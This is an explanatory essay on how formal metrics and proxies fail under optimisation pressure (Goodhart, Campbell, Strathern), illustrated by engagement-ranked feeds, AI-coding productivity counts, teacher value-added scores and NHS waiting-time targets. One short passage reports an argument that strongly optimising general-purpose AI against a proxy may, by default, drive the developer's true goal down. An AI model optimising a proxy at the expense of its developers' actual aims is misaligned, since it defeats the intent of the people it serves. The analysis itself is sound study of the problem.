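# Formal metrics in institutions and in models of users, and how they go wrong

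## What formal metrics are and how they fail

A formal metric is a number computed by a fixed rule and used to make decisions. Education officials judge schools by test scores, health ministries judge hospitals by waiting times, and social media companies choose which posts to show a user by how likely the user is to click on them. In nearly all these cases, the number stands in for something nobody has measured directly, such as good teaching or whether the user was glad to have seen the post. A useful stand-in can still diverge from what it represents, particularly once people start to act on it. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have each described how this happens, using different terms and focusing on different causes.

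### The basic terms

A *goal* is what an institution wants to bring about. A town's public library service, for example, wants residents to read things that inform or please them. It can't observe this, but it can count the loans at each branch every month. Once it uses the count to divide up the book budget, the count is a *metric*. The count is also a *proxy*, because loans stand in for the reading. If the council promises extra staff to any branch that reaches 10,000 loans a month, then 10,000 is a *target*.

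In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write the distinction as two functions. Let $s$ be a possible state of the library service, made up of its stock, opening hours and readers' habits. $G(s)$ is how good that state is by the service's own standards, and $M(s)$ is the loan count. The service cannot observe $G$, so it acts on $M$, for instance by keeping only arrangements for which $M(s) \geq c$, where $c$ is a threshold. Raising $c$ is a simple case of *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly selection, incentives or training push a metric upward. *Gaming* means raising the metric by methods that do not advance the goal.

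Now suppose the library has an app that suggests books. Its designers train a predictive model on past records. The *label* is the recorded outcome they choose for the model to predict, such as "borrowed the book within a week of seeing it". A *user model* predicts what a particular member will do, and its predictions determine what that member sees. *Engagement* is the recorded actions it learns from (clicks, loans, renewals, minutes in the app). A member who borrows six thrillers in a row has a *revealed preference* for thrillers. If she also tells the librarian that she would like to read more history, that is a *stated preference*. It isn't obvious which preference the app should serve.

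### Why institutions use numbers anyway

Without the loan count, the head of the library service divides the budget by her own judgement. She may well know things about the branches that no count would capture. But a branch that gets less money has no way to check her reasoning, a different head would have divided the money differently, and if her old branch does well in the budget every year, nobody can show whether this is favouritism. A count lets the council compare branches and years on the same terms and gives a disappointed branch something definite to dispute. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict quantitative rules largely because outsiders do not trust their personal judgement, and a rule that leaves little room for judgement is easier to defend.

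Metrics also fail for a more structural reason. Braganza (2019) argues in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* that when a society runs a competition to promote something abstract, such as good science or patient health, someone has to rank the competitors, and the ranking needs a proxy. Braganza extends this to expert judgement, since a panel that ranks applicants is also a proxy, just a more complicated one. Getting rid of the numbers therefore doesn't solve the problem, because competitors will study what the panel likes.

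Braganza's model also gives a way to say how bad a proxy is. Draw the goal and the proxy as two directions with an angle $\theta$ between them. The information that the proxy holds about the goal is

$$i = \cos\theta,$$

and it measures how much the goal gains when people work for the proxy and nothing else. At 0° the two are the same thing. At 60° the cosine is 0.5, so a person who cares only about the proxy still does half as much good as one who works directly for the goal. At 90° the effort is wasted, and beyond 90° it does harm. Library staff who thought of nothing but loans would still buy books that people want and keep the doors open, which puts the loan count somewhere below 90°. Braganza presumes that most real proxies sit there too, but that is an assumption of the model and he does not measure it. Even strong critics of metrics keep a place for them: Thomas and Uminsky (2020),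 in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, grant that data help people test hypotheses and get past hunches.

### How a user model ranks what a person sees

A bank can judge a branch by its loan count once a month, but a social media feed has to select from thousands of posts each time a user opens the app. The company can't base those selections directly on its larger aims, such as revenue and long-term user retention, because nobody can trace a single post's effect on them, but it can measure engagement immediately for every post. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan gives this as the reason nearly every large platform ranks posts mainly by predicted engagement, even though its developers know that engagement is only a proxy.

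The calculation itself is short. For each post the user model estimates the probability that this person will take each of several actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{action } k).$$

X (2026) gives this formula in the notes to the May release of the code for its "For You" feed. The notes list fifteen actions that the model predicts from a user's past engagement, including liking, replying, sharing, lingering on a post and following its author. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. After the sum, further steps reduce the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

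In this example with invented numbers, Post A is a friend's photograph of the library's new reading room, and Post B is an angry rumour that the council will close the library. The weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a report.

| Action | Weight | P for A | Adds to A | P for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
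| Report | −50 | 0.001 | −0.05 | 0.004 | −0.20 |
| Score | | | 0.35 | | 0.65 |

The rumour goes on top, although this reader is four times as likely to like the photograph as the rumour, and four times as likely to report the rumour as the photograph. If the weight on replies is lowered from 10 to 2, the photograph scores 0.19 and the rumour 0.01, so the order flips. The two posts tie when the weight is exactly 5. The order changed because someone decided that a reply was worth less compared with a like. The predictions stayed the same, and they may be perfectly accurate. The formula also leaves out anything that isn't recorded, such as a reader's regret, all evening, about the argument they had after replying to the rumour.

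### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had kept a stable relationship with it. Thomas and Uminsky recount that in most cases the relationship broke down after the bank adopted the target. Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control.

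The American psychologist Donald Campbell probably made this point earlier, in versions that go back to 1969. In his best-known version, "the more" people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the likelier it is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it was supposed to track.

The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In a 1997 article on audit in British universities, she condensed the idea to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

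These are three different claims. Goodhart's is about a correlation between two quantities, which can fail without any dishonesty because it held under one policy and there was no reason to expect it to hold under another. Campbell's is about people under pressure. He says that corruption increases as the number is used more, and that the teaching or policing itself is damaged as well as the number, a harm the other two leave out. Strathern's version is the easiest to remember but the least careful, since it drops Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more".

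It also invites the wrong inference that a target does no good if it makes the measure less informative. If the council's 10,000-loan target leads every branch to open on Sundays, the town may read more, even though loan counts will be a poorer guide to which branch is best run because all the branches now have high counts. Evidence about whether the number stays informative doesn't settle whether the goal advances, or vice versa.

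### Four routes to failure

The word "pressure" covers several mechanisms that call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation that makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse, and they sort the ways this can happen into four types.

Regressional Goodhart affects every inexact metric, even when nobody does anything wrong. Suppose the library service gives a prize to the branch with the most loans in March. Loans depend partly on how well a branch serves its readers and partly on luck, such as a school project that brings in sixty children. The winner is probably both good and lucky, so its April figure will probably be lower. In symbols, $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $M$ is the number of loans and $G$ is the part due to good service. Choosing the branch with the highest $M$ tends to select for high noise as well as high $G$.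 How far the winner falls back depends on how much of the variation between branches is noise.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score on a metric reaches cases unlike those in which anyone checked the metric. Among ordinary library branches, more loans mean more reading. But when the library service searches the whole country for the branch with the most loans, it finds one that sends picture books to nurseries in crates of fifty, where a loan no longer indicates the same amount of reading. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was designed for, so the usual link between measured wind and storm damage fails in the worst storms. Similarly, a straight line fitted to a gentle curve has a small error within the observed range and a large one far outside it.

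Both of those routes require only a choice among states that already exist, whereas causal Goodhart begins when the people in charge change something. Say the service notices that branches with short loan periods have high counts, and cuts the period everywhere from four weeks to two. Readers still take as long to finish a book, so they renew, and each renewal counts as a loan. The count jumps, but people read no more than before. Causal Goodhart can happen even when no one has a false belief about the system. A developer with an accurate model of where the wind blows may build so many windmills in one place that they alter the wind.

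Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. A library branch manager who is 400 loans short of the target can borrow 400 books on her own card on Friday and return them on Monday. The traditional example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed cobras, though the history is doubtful. A better-documented case is the American bank Wells Fargo, which measured lasting customer relationships by the number of products sold to each existing customer and put its employees under intense pressure to raise that number. Thomas and Uminsky relate that this led to 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts that customers had not agreed to.

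The four often occur together, and it can be hard to tell which one explains a given failure. The distinction matters mostly for choosing a remedy, since an audit can catch the manager with 400 books but can't remove the effect of luck from the March figures.

### A proxy that was wrong from the start

Some proxies never tracked the goal, unlike those in the four routes, which tracked it at some point and then stopped. Thomas and Uminsky describe work by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who looked for the entries in a patient's medical record that best predict a future stroke. Several of the strongest predictors made no medical sense: an accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy. The label for stroke recorded who had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and left with a billing code for stroke, rather than who had lost oxygen to part of the brain. People with good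 insurance or time off work get that care more readily, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

The fault here was the choice of label. Nobody gamed the metric or pushed it to an extreme, so easing the pressure on it, a sensible first response to the other failures, would not have helped. A better algorithm or more data of the same kind would not have helped either, because a more accurate model would only predict the wrong outcome more accurately. The usual statistical checks also miss the problem, because they compare predictions with the label. Ordinary proxies that people rarely question have the same problem. Arrests are used to measure crime, though they also depend on where the police patrol, and clicks are used to measure what people like.

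### Software output under AI coding tools

Software companies are a current example, because AI tools have rapidly increased the kinds of output that are easy to count. Developers save each set of related changes as a *commit*. To add their work to the shared code, they open a *pull request*, which colleagues review and then merge. A *release* is a version that goes out to users.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The count roughly doubled, from 21.2 per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

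Most of the evidence suggests that the engineers did not simply split the same work into smaller pieces, as Goodhart's law might lead one to suspect. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The timing also fits poorly with gaming. Output hardly changed at the announcement, rose by about 12% when a given developer started to use the tools, and kept rising as that developer used them more. The checks by He and colleagues are evidence against gaming but, as they caution, don't measure what the added code was worth.

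The count of merged pull requests captured the speed-up but not the shift from human towards automated review. The number of pull requests tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, stayed flat as a share of the total. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reverts are also a coarse proxy, since they miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

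The tools also don't account for all of the doubling. Developers chose when to adopt them, and the researchers' main estimate, which compares developers within the same calendar month, is a gain of 1.46 times. The researchers consider even that closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, since this company had many new code repositories and no limit on its AI budget.

A larger study measures the same work at several points between the keyboard and the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people on the code-hosting site GitHub. Their estimates for the combined effect of three generations of tools shrink at every stage:

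| What one counts | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Every row is a possible productivity metric. A manager who chose lines of code would report a seventeenfold improvement, and one who chose releases would report 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the newest tools, which are autonomous agents. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) explains that these agents cannot publish a release themselves and that the researchers estimated no release effect for them. Even without those agents, the increase is 140% for commits and 30% for releases.

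Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the need for people to review the code, test it and decide whether it is ready. Extra code is a poor substitute for that work. In their model, even unlimited free code would raise final output by only a finite amount.

The number of releases is also a proxy. The researchers found more new apps overall across four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet; the data aren't enough to tell which. The figures also exclude software that companies build for business customers or for themselves, so they can't be used to determine how much the extra pull requests were worth at the company with the doubling target.

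## Teacher value-added scores: selecting people on a noisy measure

The library branch that wins a prize for its March loans was probably lucky as well as good. School districts face the same problem when they rank teachers by test results, and they can use those rankings to award bonuses or dismiss teachers. A *value-added score* estimates how much more or less a teacher's pupils learned, as measured by a standardised test, than similar pupils learn with an average teacher. It is a proxy for the part of good teaching that shows up in tests. By the early 2010s, districts including Washington and Los Angeles had begun to calculate these scores, and some economists wanted districts to replace the lowest-scoring teachers.

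### From test results to a score

A class's average test result depends heavily on who is in the class, so it's a poor guide to the teaching. A value-added model first predicts each pupil's result from what the school already knows about the pupil. It then credits the teacher with the difference between the prediction and the actual result. Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, sets out the usual steps, starting with a regression:

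$$A_{it} = \alpha_j + X_{it}\beta + \epsilon_{it}.$$

Here $A_{it}$ is the test score of pupil $i$ at the end of year $t$, and $X_{it}$ is a list of the pupil's characteristics. The most important is last year's score, and some models add others, such as poverty, disability and command of English. The regression finds the weights $\beta$ that best link those characteristics to scores. The term $\alpha_j$ is teacher $j$'s average contribution, and the error term $\epsilon_{it}$ covers everything else, such as a bad night's sleep or a talent that earlier tests didn't measure.

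The analyst then subtracts the predicted part, $X_{it}\beta$, from each pupil's score and averages the remainder over the class. If a class of 25 does 0.20 standard deviations better than predicted, the raw estimate for the teacher is +0.20. A standard deviation is a unit of spread, and in a bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average.

Some of that is luck, so the last step shrinks the estimate toward the average. In its simplest form,

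$$\hat{\mu}_j = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2/n}\,\bar{A}_j,$$

where $\bar{A}_j$ is the raw estimate, $n$ is the number of pupils, $\sigma_\mu$ is the spread of true effects among teachers and $\sigma_\epsilon$ is the spread of the pupil-level errors. Take invented values of 0.12 for the teachers and 0.8 for the pupils. With 25 pupils the fraction is 0.36, and the +0.20 shrinks to +0.07. If the teacher had kept up the same average over three such classes, the fraction would be 0.63 and the estimate +0.13.

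Shrinkage corrects the size of the scores but mostly leaves their order unchanged. If all teachers have the same number of pupils, the formula multiplies every estimate by the same fraction, so the teachers with the lowest scores still rank lowest.

### Noise, which more data reduces, and bias, which it doesn't

In *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, a report for the research arm of the US Department of Education, Schochet and Chiang (2010) estimated how often such scores would lead a district to misclassify teachers. They considered a district that compares each upper elementary teacher with the district average and uses a statistical test to identify low and high performers. The test can flag a teacher who isn't unusual (a type I error) or miss one who is (type II). In their simulations, both error rates are about 35% with one year of data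 and about 25% with three. Averaged over all the teachers the district could misclassify, the rates are lower, at 10% for false positives and 20% for false negatives. Scores for whole schools have less error.

Noise this large also makes scores unstable from year to year. In the invented example with one class of 25, the correlation between a teacher's score and true effect is 0.6, the square root of the shrinkage fraction. If the errors in two successive years are unrelated, the correlation between the two years' scores is only 0.36. Just over a third of the teachers in the bottom fifth one year would be there again the next, compared with a fifth if the scores were pure chance, and a teacher who moved out of it may not have changed.

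More years of data would cure this if all the error were noise, but some of it isn't. Rothstein splits the class average into four parts:

$$\bar{A}_{jt} = \mu_j + b_j + v_{jt} + e_{jt}.$$

The first, $\mu_j$, is the teacher's real effect. The last, $e_{jt}$, is noise, such as a dog barking on test day. The middle two come from how schools assign pupils to classes. A head teacher may happen to fill one class with promising children this year, which goes into $v_{jt}$. But a teacher with a reputation for handling hyperactive children may get them every year, and if the model's controls don't fully capture how those children will do, the resulting error, $b_j$, also repeats every year. Shrinkage keeps the part of the score that is stable over time, and since $b_j$ is as stable as $\mu_j$, it keeps both.

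One test for this kind of sorting checks whether teachers predict their pupils' scores from the year before. Fifth-grade teachers can't have affected their pupils' fourth-grade scores, but a study that the Economic Policy Institute describes found that they predicted those scores well. Evidently classes differ in ways that the model's controls missed. The test doesn't measure how much these differences contribute to a typical teacher's value-added score, which became the subject of a long dispute.

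### What selection on a noisy score achieves

Suppose for now that sorting is no problem and all the error is noise. Write $G$ for a teacher's true effect and $M = G + \xi$ for the score, where $\xi$ is an error unrelated to $G$. The correlation between score and true effect is then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the true effects. If both $G$ and $\xi$ follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, there is a simple rule for any group of teachers that a district picks by score. Measured in standard deviations, the group's average distance from the mean on $G$ is $\rho$ times its average distance on $M$.

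If the score has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, the bottom 5% of teachers, whom the proposal would replace, average 2.06 standard deviations below the mean on the score but only $0.6 \times 2.06 = 1.24$ below on true quality. The rest of the gap is bad luck. This is the regressional failure from the earlier taxonomy. Shrunken scores already allow for it, since they correctly predict the group's average of 1.24 below.

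The scores don't show which of the dismissed teachers were unlucky. In the same model, only about three in ten of them belong to the worst 5% by true quality, and about one in fifteen is better than average. The district still gains, because the average replacement is 1.24 standard deviations better than the average dismissed teacher. But that gain doesn't settle whether it is fair to dismiss the teachers who are better than average.

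If a district used a much better score, with a correlation of 0.9, to give prizes to its top-scoring teachers, the arithmetic for increasingly strict selection would be as follows.

| Teachers selected | Average on the score | Average on true quality | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.58 | 0.65 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.40 | 0.54 |
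| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 3.03 | 0.47 |

The correlation drops because prizewinners all have similar scores, while their errors differ nearly as much as before. Strathern's slogan holds in the sense that the score is a mediocre guide to who is best among the top 1%, but the true quality of the selected group still rises in every row. So a falling correlation inside the selected group is not evidence that selection has started to hurt, or even that it has stopped helping.

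### What changes when large errors are common

That reassuring result depends on the bell curve, on which very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the equation $M = G + \xi$ but change the *tails* of the distributions, which determine how quickly large values become rare. They call it *weak Goodhart* when selecting harder on the metric eventually stops improving the goal, and *strong Goodhart* when it eventually makes the goal worse.

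If a good teacher and a poor teacher both score above a cutoff $m$, the poor teacher needed a larger error to do so. The difference comes from how far above the cutoff each of them is likely to score.

With an exponential error, the expected overshoot is the same however large an error a teacher needs to clear the bar. The two teachers land equally far above the bar on average, so their scores no longer indicate which is better. If the goal also has a ceiling (El-Mhamdi and Hoang let it range from 0 to 1), raising the bar past a certain threshold doesn't change the average quality of the selected group, a result called weak Goodhart.

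A power-law error has a thicker tail. The probability density of an error of size $x$ falls off like $x^{-\beta}$, so a huge error is unlikely but not absurdly so. The expected overshoot now grows in proportion to the error needed. For a person of quality $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid M \geq m,\ G=g] = m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}.$$

With the bar at 4 and $\beta$ at 3.5, a teacher of quality 1 who clears the bar has an expected score of 6, and a teacher of quality 0 who clears it has an expected score of 6.67. Among those above the bar, the higher scorer is now more likely to be the worse teacher. As the bar rises, the average quality of the selected group first goes up and then falls until it is no better than the average of a random draw, a pattern called strong Goodhart. In this setting, the district loses the whole benefit of selecting but doesn't end up below where it started.

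With normal errors, by contrast, the expected overshoot shrinks as the error needed grows, so the better teacher still tends to land higher. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several combinations:

| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Goal keeps rising; correlation within the group fades very slowly |
| Has a ceiling | Exponential | Goal rises, then stays level (weak) |
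| Has a ceiling | Power law | Goal rises, then falls back (strong) |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Correlation within the group approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Correlation within the group turns negative (strong) |

They also report a numerical experiment with a log-normal error, in which the goal seems to rise, fall and rise again. They have not proved this, and they warn that the computation may be unreliable.

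El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb that the smallest fraction of candidates one can safely select is about $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$, that is nearly half of the candidates. At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. No test of teaching comes close to that, so if the rule held in general, a district could hardly use value-added scores for anything.

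But the rule comes from the case where errors have thick tails and the goal has a ceiling. There, selecting fewer than roughly $\varepsilon$ of the candidates means setting the cutoff above the highest quality that anyone has, so everybody who clears it does so partly because of an error. With normal distributions, quality has no ceiling, and large errors are rare enough that expected quality always rises with the score. At a correlation of 0.9, each extra point of score adds 0.81 of a point of expected quality, at any score. That is why the top 1% in the earlier table were so good, even though the selection was some fifty times stricter than the rule allows. The rule can also be far too cautious when errors do have thick tails. In one example where both goal and error follow power laws, $\varepsilon$ is 1/256, but strong Goodhart sets in only when one selects about one candidate in four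 million.

Applying these theorems to teachers requires knowing how the errors are distributed. The luck in a class average is the sum of many small accidents among 25 pupils, and such sums tend toward a bell curve. Thick tails would have to come from other sources, such as a clerk who matches a teacher to the wrong class or a colleague who changes pupils' answers.

### When the error depends on the goal

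The results so far also assume that the size of the error doesn't depend on true quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop this assumption in their last theorem, and the floor disappears. They construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst, so extreme errors are most common there. As the bar rises, the people who clear it come increasingly from the worst levels, and their average on the goal falls without limit. The example is artificial and proves only that this can happen, but it shows that checking the average and variance of the errors isn't enough to rule it out.

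They also simulate a recommendation algorithm, where this kind of dependence arises less artificially. At each step, the algorithm shows a user an item, represented by a point on a line, and the user says whether they want more or less of that quality. The user has a true preference, but habit pulls their answers toward what they have already seen. The designers test 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a measure of satisfaction that includes the correct true preference but underestimates the strength of the habit. The measure and real satisfaction correlate at 0.8 across the versions. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, has a real satisfaction of 986, while the best available version has 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say this isn't compelling evidence about real systems. It is still a good reason not to assume that a correlation of 0.8 makes it safe to pick the top scorer.

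Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much stronger conclusion. They cite later mathematical results in which strong optimisation can decrease the developer's goal without bound, and they argue that this is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They want a limit on how far developers optimise such systems, because nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. The step from "can" to "plausibly the default" is weak because it depends on their judgement that the gap between what a developer wants and what a system learns is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome, and they don't measure that gap.

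Teachers' scores can be checked against how their pupils do as adults, so we don't have to rely on a judgement about defaults. If high scores mostly reflected chance errors or how pupils were sorted into classes, the pupils of high-scoring teachers should do no better as adults than we would have expected anyway.

### Pupils' later lives

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, linked the school records of a large urban district from 1989 to 2009 to federal tax records and followed about a million children into adulthood. Their first method regresses an adult outcome on the value-added score of a pupil's teacher:

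$$Y_{it} = a + \kappa_g\,\hat{m}_{jt} + \eta_{it},$$

where $Y_{it}$ is the pupil's adult earnings after adjustment for characteristics such as earlier test scores, $\hat{m}_{jt}$ is the teacher's estimated score in standard deviations, and $\kappa_g$ is the effect of having a teacher one standard deviation better in grade $g$. A single year with such a teacher raises earnings at age 28 by 1.3% and the chance of attending college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37%. It also makes pupils less likely to have a child as a teenager.

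This method works only if nothing unmeasured both helps a pupil in later life and affects which teacher the pupil gets. Chetty and colleagues call that a very strong assumption, so they tried a second method based on staff turnover. When a high-scoring fourth-grade teacher leaves a school, the next year's fourth-graders get weaker teaching on average than the children one year ahead of them, for reasons that presumably have little to do with the children. Comparing successive year groups gave an effect on college attendance of 0.86 points, almost the same as before. The second method was too imprecise to be informative about earnings, so the 1.3% rests on the first method alone.

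They then estimated the gain from the proposal to replace the bottom 5% of teachers. If a district knew each teacher's true value-added, replacing one of those teachers with an average one would raise the present value of pupils' lifetime income by about $250,000 per classroom. With scores based on three years of noisy data, the gain falls to $185,000. In the simple normal model, a correlation of about 0.74 between score and true effect would produce a drop of that size. Noise thus removes about a quarter of the gain, but what remains is still about ten times the extra salary that, on one estimate, teachers would require for bearing the risk of such evaluations.

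The study also misses any part of a teacher's influence on earnings that doesn't go along with an influence on test scores. Some teachers may greatly improve their pupils' later lives by teaching skills the tests don't cover, and a district that dismisses people by value-added scores could lose those teachers.

Rothstein repeated the analysis on data from North Carolina and got nearly the same numbers. He then tested whether turnover works as a natural experiment. If it does, a change in the teaching staff should be unrelated to the incoming pupils' scores from the year before, since the new teachers hadn't taught them yet. But where the staff's average value-added score rose by one unit, the pupils' previous scores were already higher by 0.144, so some of the apparent improvement in teaching was due to better-prepared pupils.

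After allowing for this, he estimates that a predicted difference of one unit between teachers corresponds to a real difference of about 0.85. On reasonable assumptions, the variance of the lasting bias $b_j$ is between 10% and 35% of the variance of teachers' real effects. He describes this as less than critics had feared but enough to misclassify many teachers with unusual classes. The bias also gives every teacher a reason to seek pupils who will inflate the score. He has stronger doubts about the long-term results. Adding controls for observed differences between pupils makes the estimated effects on later life 33% to 80% smaller, depending on the outcome, and in the turnover analysis none of the estimates with controls differ significantly from zero.

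Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) reject all of Rothstein's criticisms in a reply also titled *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*. They built artificial data that satisfied every assumption of their method and found the troubling correlation he had reported there too. They attribute it to the use of earlier test results in calculating the teachers' scores, and conclude that his check would reject even a valid experiment. They also argue that his way of adding controls gives misleading estimates of long-term effects, and they point to a separate team that replicated both sides' findings in Los Angeles and saw no cause for concern.

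The simulation is strong evidence that the correlation alone does not prove bias. It does less to explain another of Rothstein's findings, that the same pattern appears when he replaces pupils' earlier scores with predictions from race, ethnicity and eligibility for free school lunches. The two sides are closer on test results than the tone of their exchange suggests. Whether the right figure is 0.85 or 1, teachers with high scores raise test results more than teachers with low ones. The effect on earnings is much less certain, and the dollar figures depend on it.

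### When jobs depend on the score

Chetty and colleagues expect gains from using the scores only if the scores remain about as good a signal of teachers' long-term effects once districts evaluate teachers by them. Whether they will is Campbell's worry, and records of past pupils' outcomes can't settle it, because teachers may shift their effort toward the test once their jobs depend on it.

In 2009 the public schools of Washington, DC, introduced IMPACT, an evaluation system with unusually large bonuses and a real threat of dismissal. Its ratings combined several measures, including structured classroom observations, so a teacher couldn't get a good rating through test scores alone. In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, Dee and Wyckoff compared teachers whose ratings fell just above or just below the thresholds for these consequences. Near a threshold, noise largely decides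 which side a teacher falls on. This is unfair to individual teachers, but it makes the comparison useful because the two groups should be otherwise alike.

In Washington, the threat of dismissal raised the share of low-rated teachers who left voluntarily by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations, and the prospect of a large bonus improved high performers by 0.24. The simple selection model omits these improvements because it treats each teacher's quality as fixed, so the district can gain only by replacing people.

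These numbers deserve less weight than their precision suggests. The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that reviews education research, examined the 2013 working paper and found that none of the paper's analyses met its standards (WWC 2014). The paper didn't give enough information to check whether the groups on either side of a threshold were alike to begin with. The review didn't demonstrate an error, and it didn't cover the article that followed in 2015. "Improved" here also means a higher rating, which isn't the same thing as more learning, even when the rating draws on several measures.

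Elsewhere, teachers or principals responded to pressure by fraudulently altering pupils' test results. Thomas and Uminsky list Georgia, Indiana, Massachusetts, Nevada, Virginia and Texas among the states where this happened. In a value-added system, this harms the next teacher as well as the pupils. The model predicts this year's result from last year's, so an inflated result last year raises the standard that the next teacher has to meet. Thomas and Uminsky note that honest teachers may lose their jobs when their pupils' results merely return to normal.

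Suppose a fourth-grade teacher has raised every pupil's result by half a standard deviation, and the model gives last year's result a weight of 0.7. The model then predicts fifth-grade results that are 0.35 standard deviations too high for that class. In the invented example from the start of this section, raw scores based on one class have a spread of 0.20, so an average fifth-grade teacher with average luck would score 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, in the bottom 5%. A larger class wouldn't reduce this error, because it is the same for every pupil.

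## Waiting-time targets in the English health service

When teachers alter pupils' answers, the scores become less trustworthy, but this doesn't show whether pupils would have learned more without the targets. The British health service allows a more direct comparison. From the late 1990s, England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each ran their own part of the National Health Service (NHS), and only England made managers' jobs and reputations depend on waiting times. English managers gamed the targets in many ways, but their patients also waited much less than those in the other three countries.

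### Star ratings and two time limits

From 2001 to 2005 the government gave every English hospital trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals, an annual rating of zero to three stars. Ambulance trusts joined in 2002. The ratings depended most on a few key targets, which for hospitals mainly concerned waiting times. Three-star trusts gained some freedom from central oversight. The health secretary called the first 12 zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). Nurses at one zero-rated hospital demanded changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. Bevan and Hood (2006) call the system "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

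The emergency department target required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. It took full effect in December 2004, and the government relaxed it to 95% in November 2010. By 2011 a hospital that missed the 95% mark in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, roughly twice what it earned from an average emergency patient.

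The ambulance target required crews to reach 75% of category A calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The government justified the target by pointing to deaths from heart attacks. In a Scottish study of people whose hearts had stopped and whom an ambulance crew reached within 14 minutes, 6% survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that 8% would have survived if crews had reached them within eight minutes, and 10% within five. Some medical evidence therefore supported using response time as a proxy for survival, although eight minutes has no special significance for a patient whose heart has stopped.

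### What happens to the work nobody measures

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of jobs in which an employer can measure one task but not another. Take an eye clinic that sees new patients and also gives follow-up appointments to existing ones, and suppose a target covers only the new patients. Let $t_1$ be the staff's effort on new appointments and $t_2$ their effort on follow-ups. With invented numbers, what the staff get out of their work is

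$$6(t_1+t_2) + a\,t_1 - \tfrac12 t_1^2 - \tfrac12 t_2^2 - \tfrac12 t_1 t_2.$$

The 6 is the satisfaction staff get from each unit of effort on either task, because they care about patients. The employer adds a reward $a$ for each unit of effort on new appointments. The negative terms represent how tiring the work is, and the last one means that the more staff do of one task, the more tiring extra effort on the other becomes.

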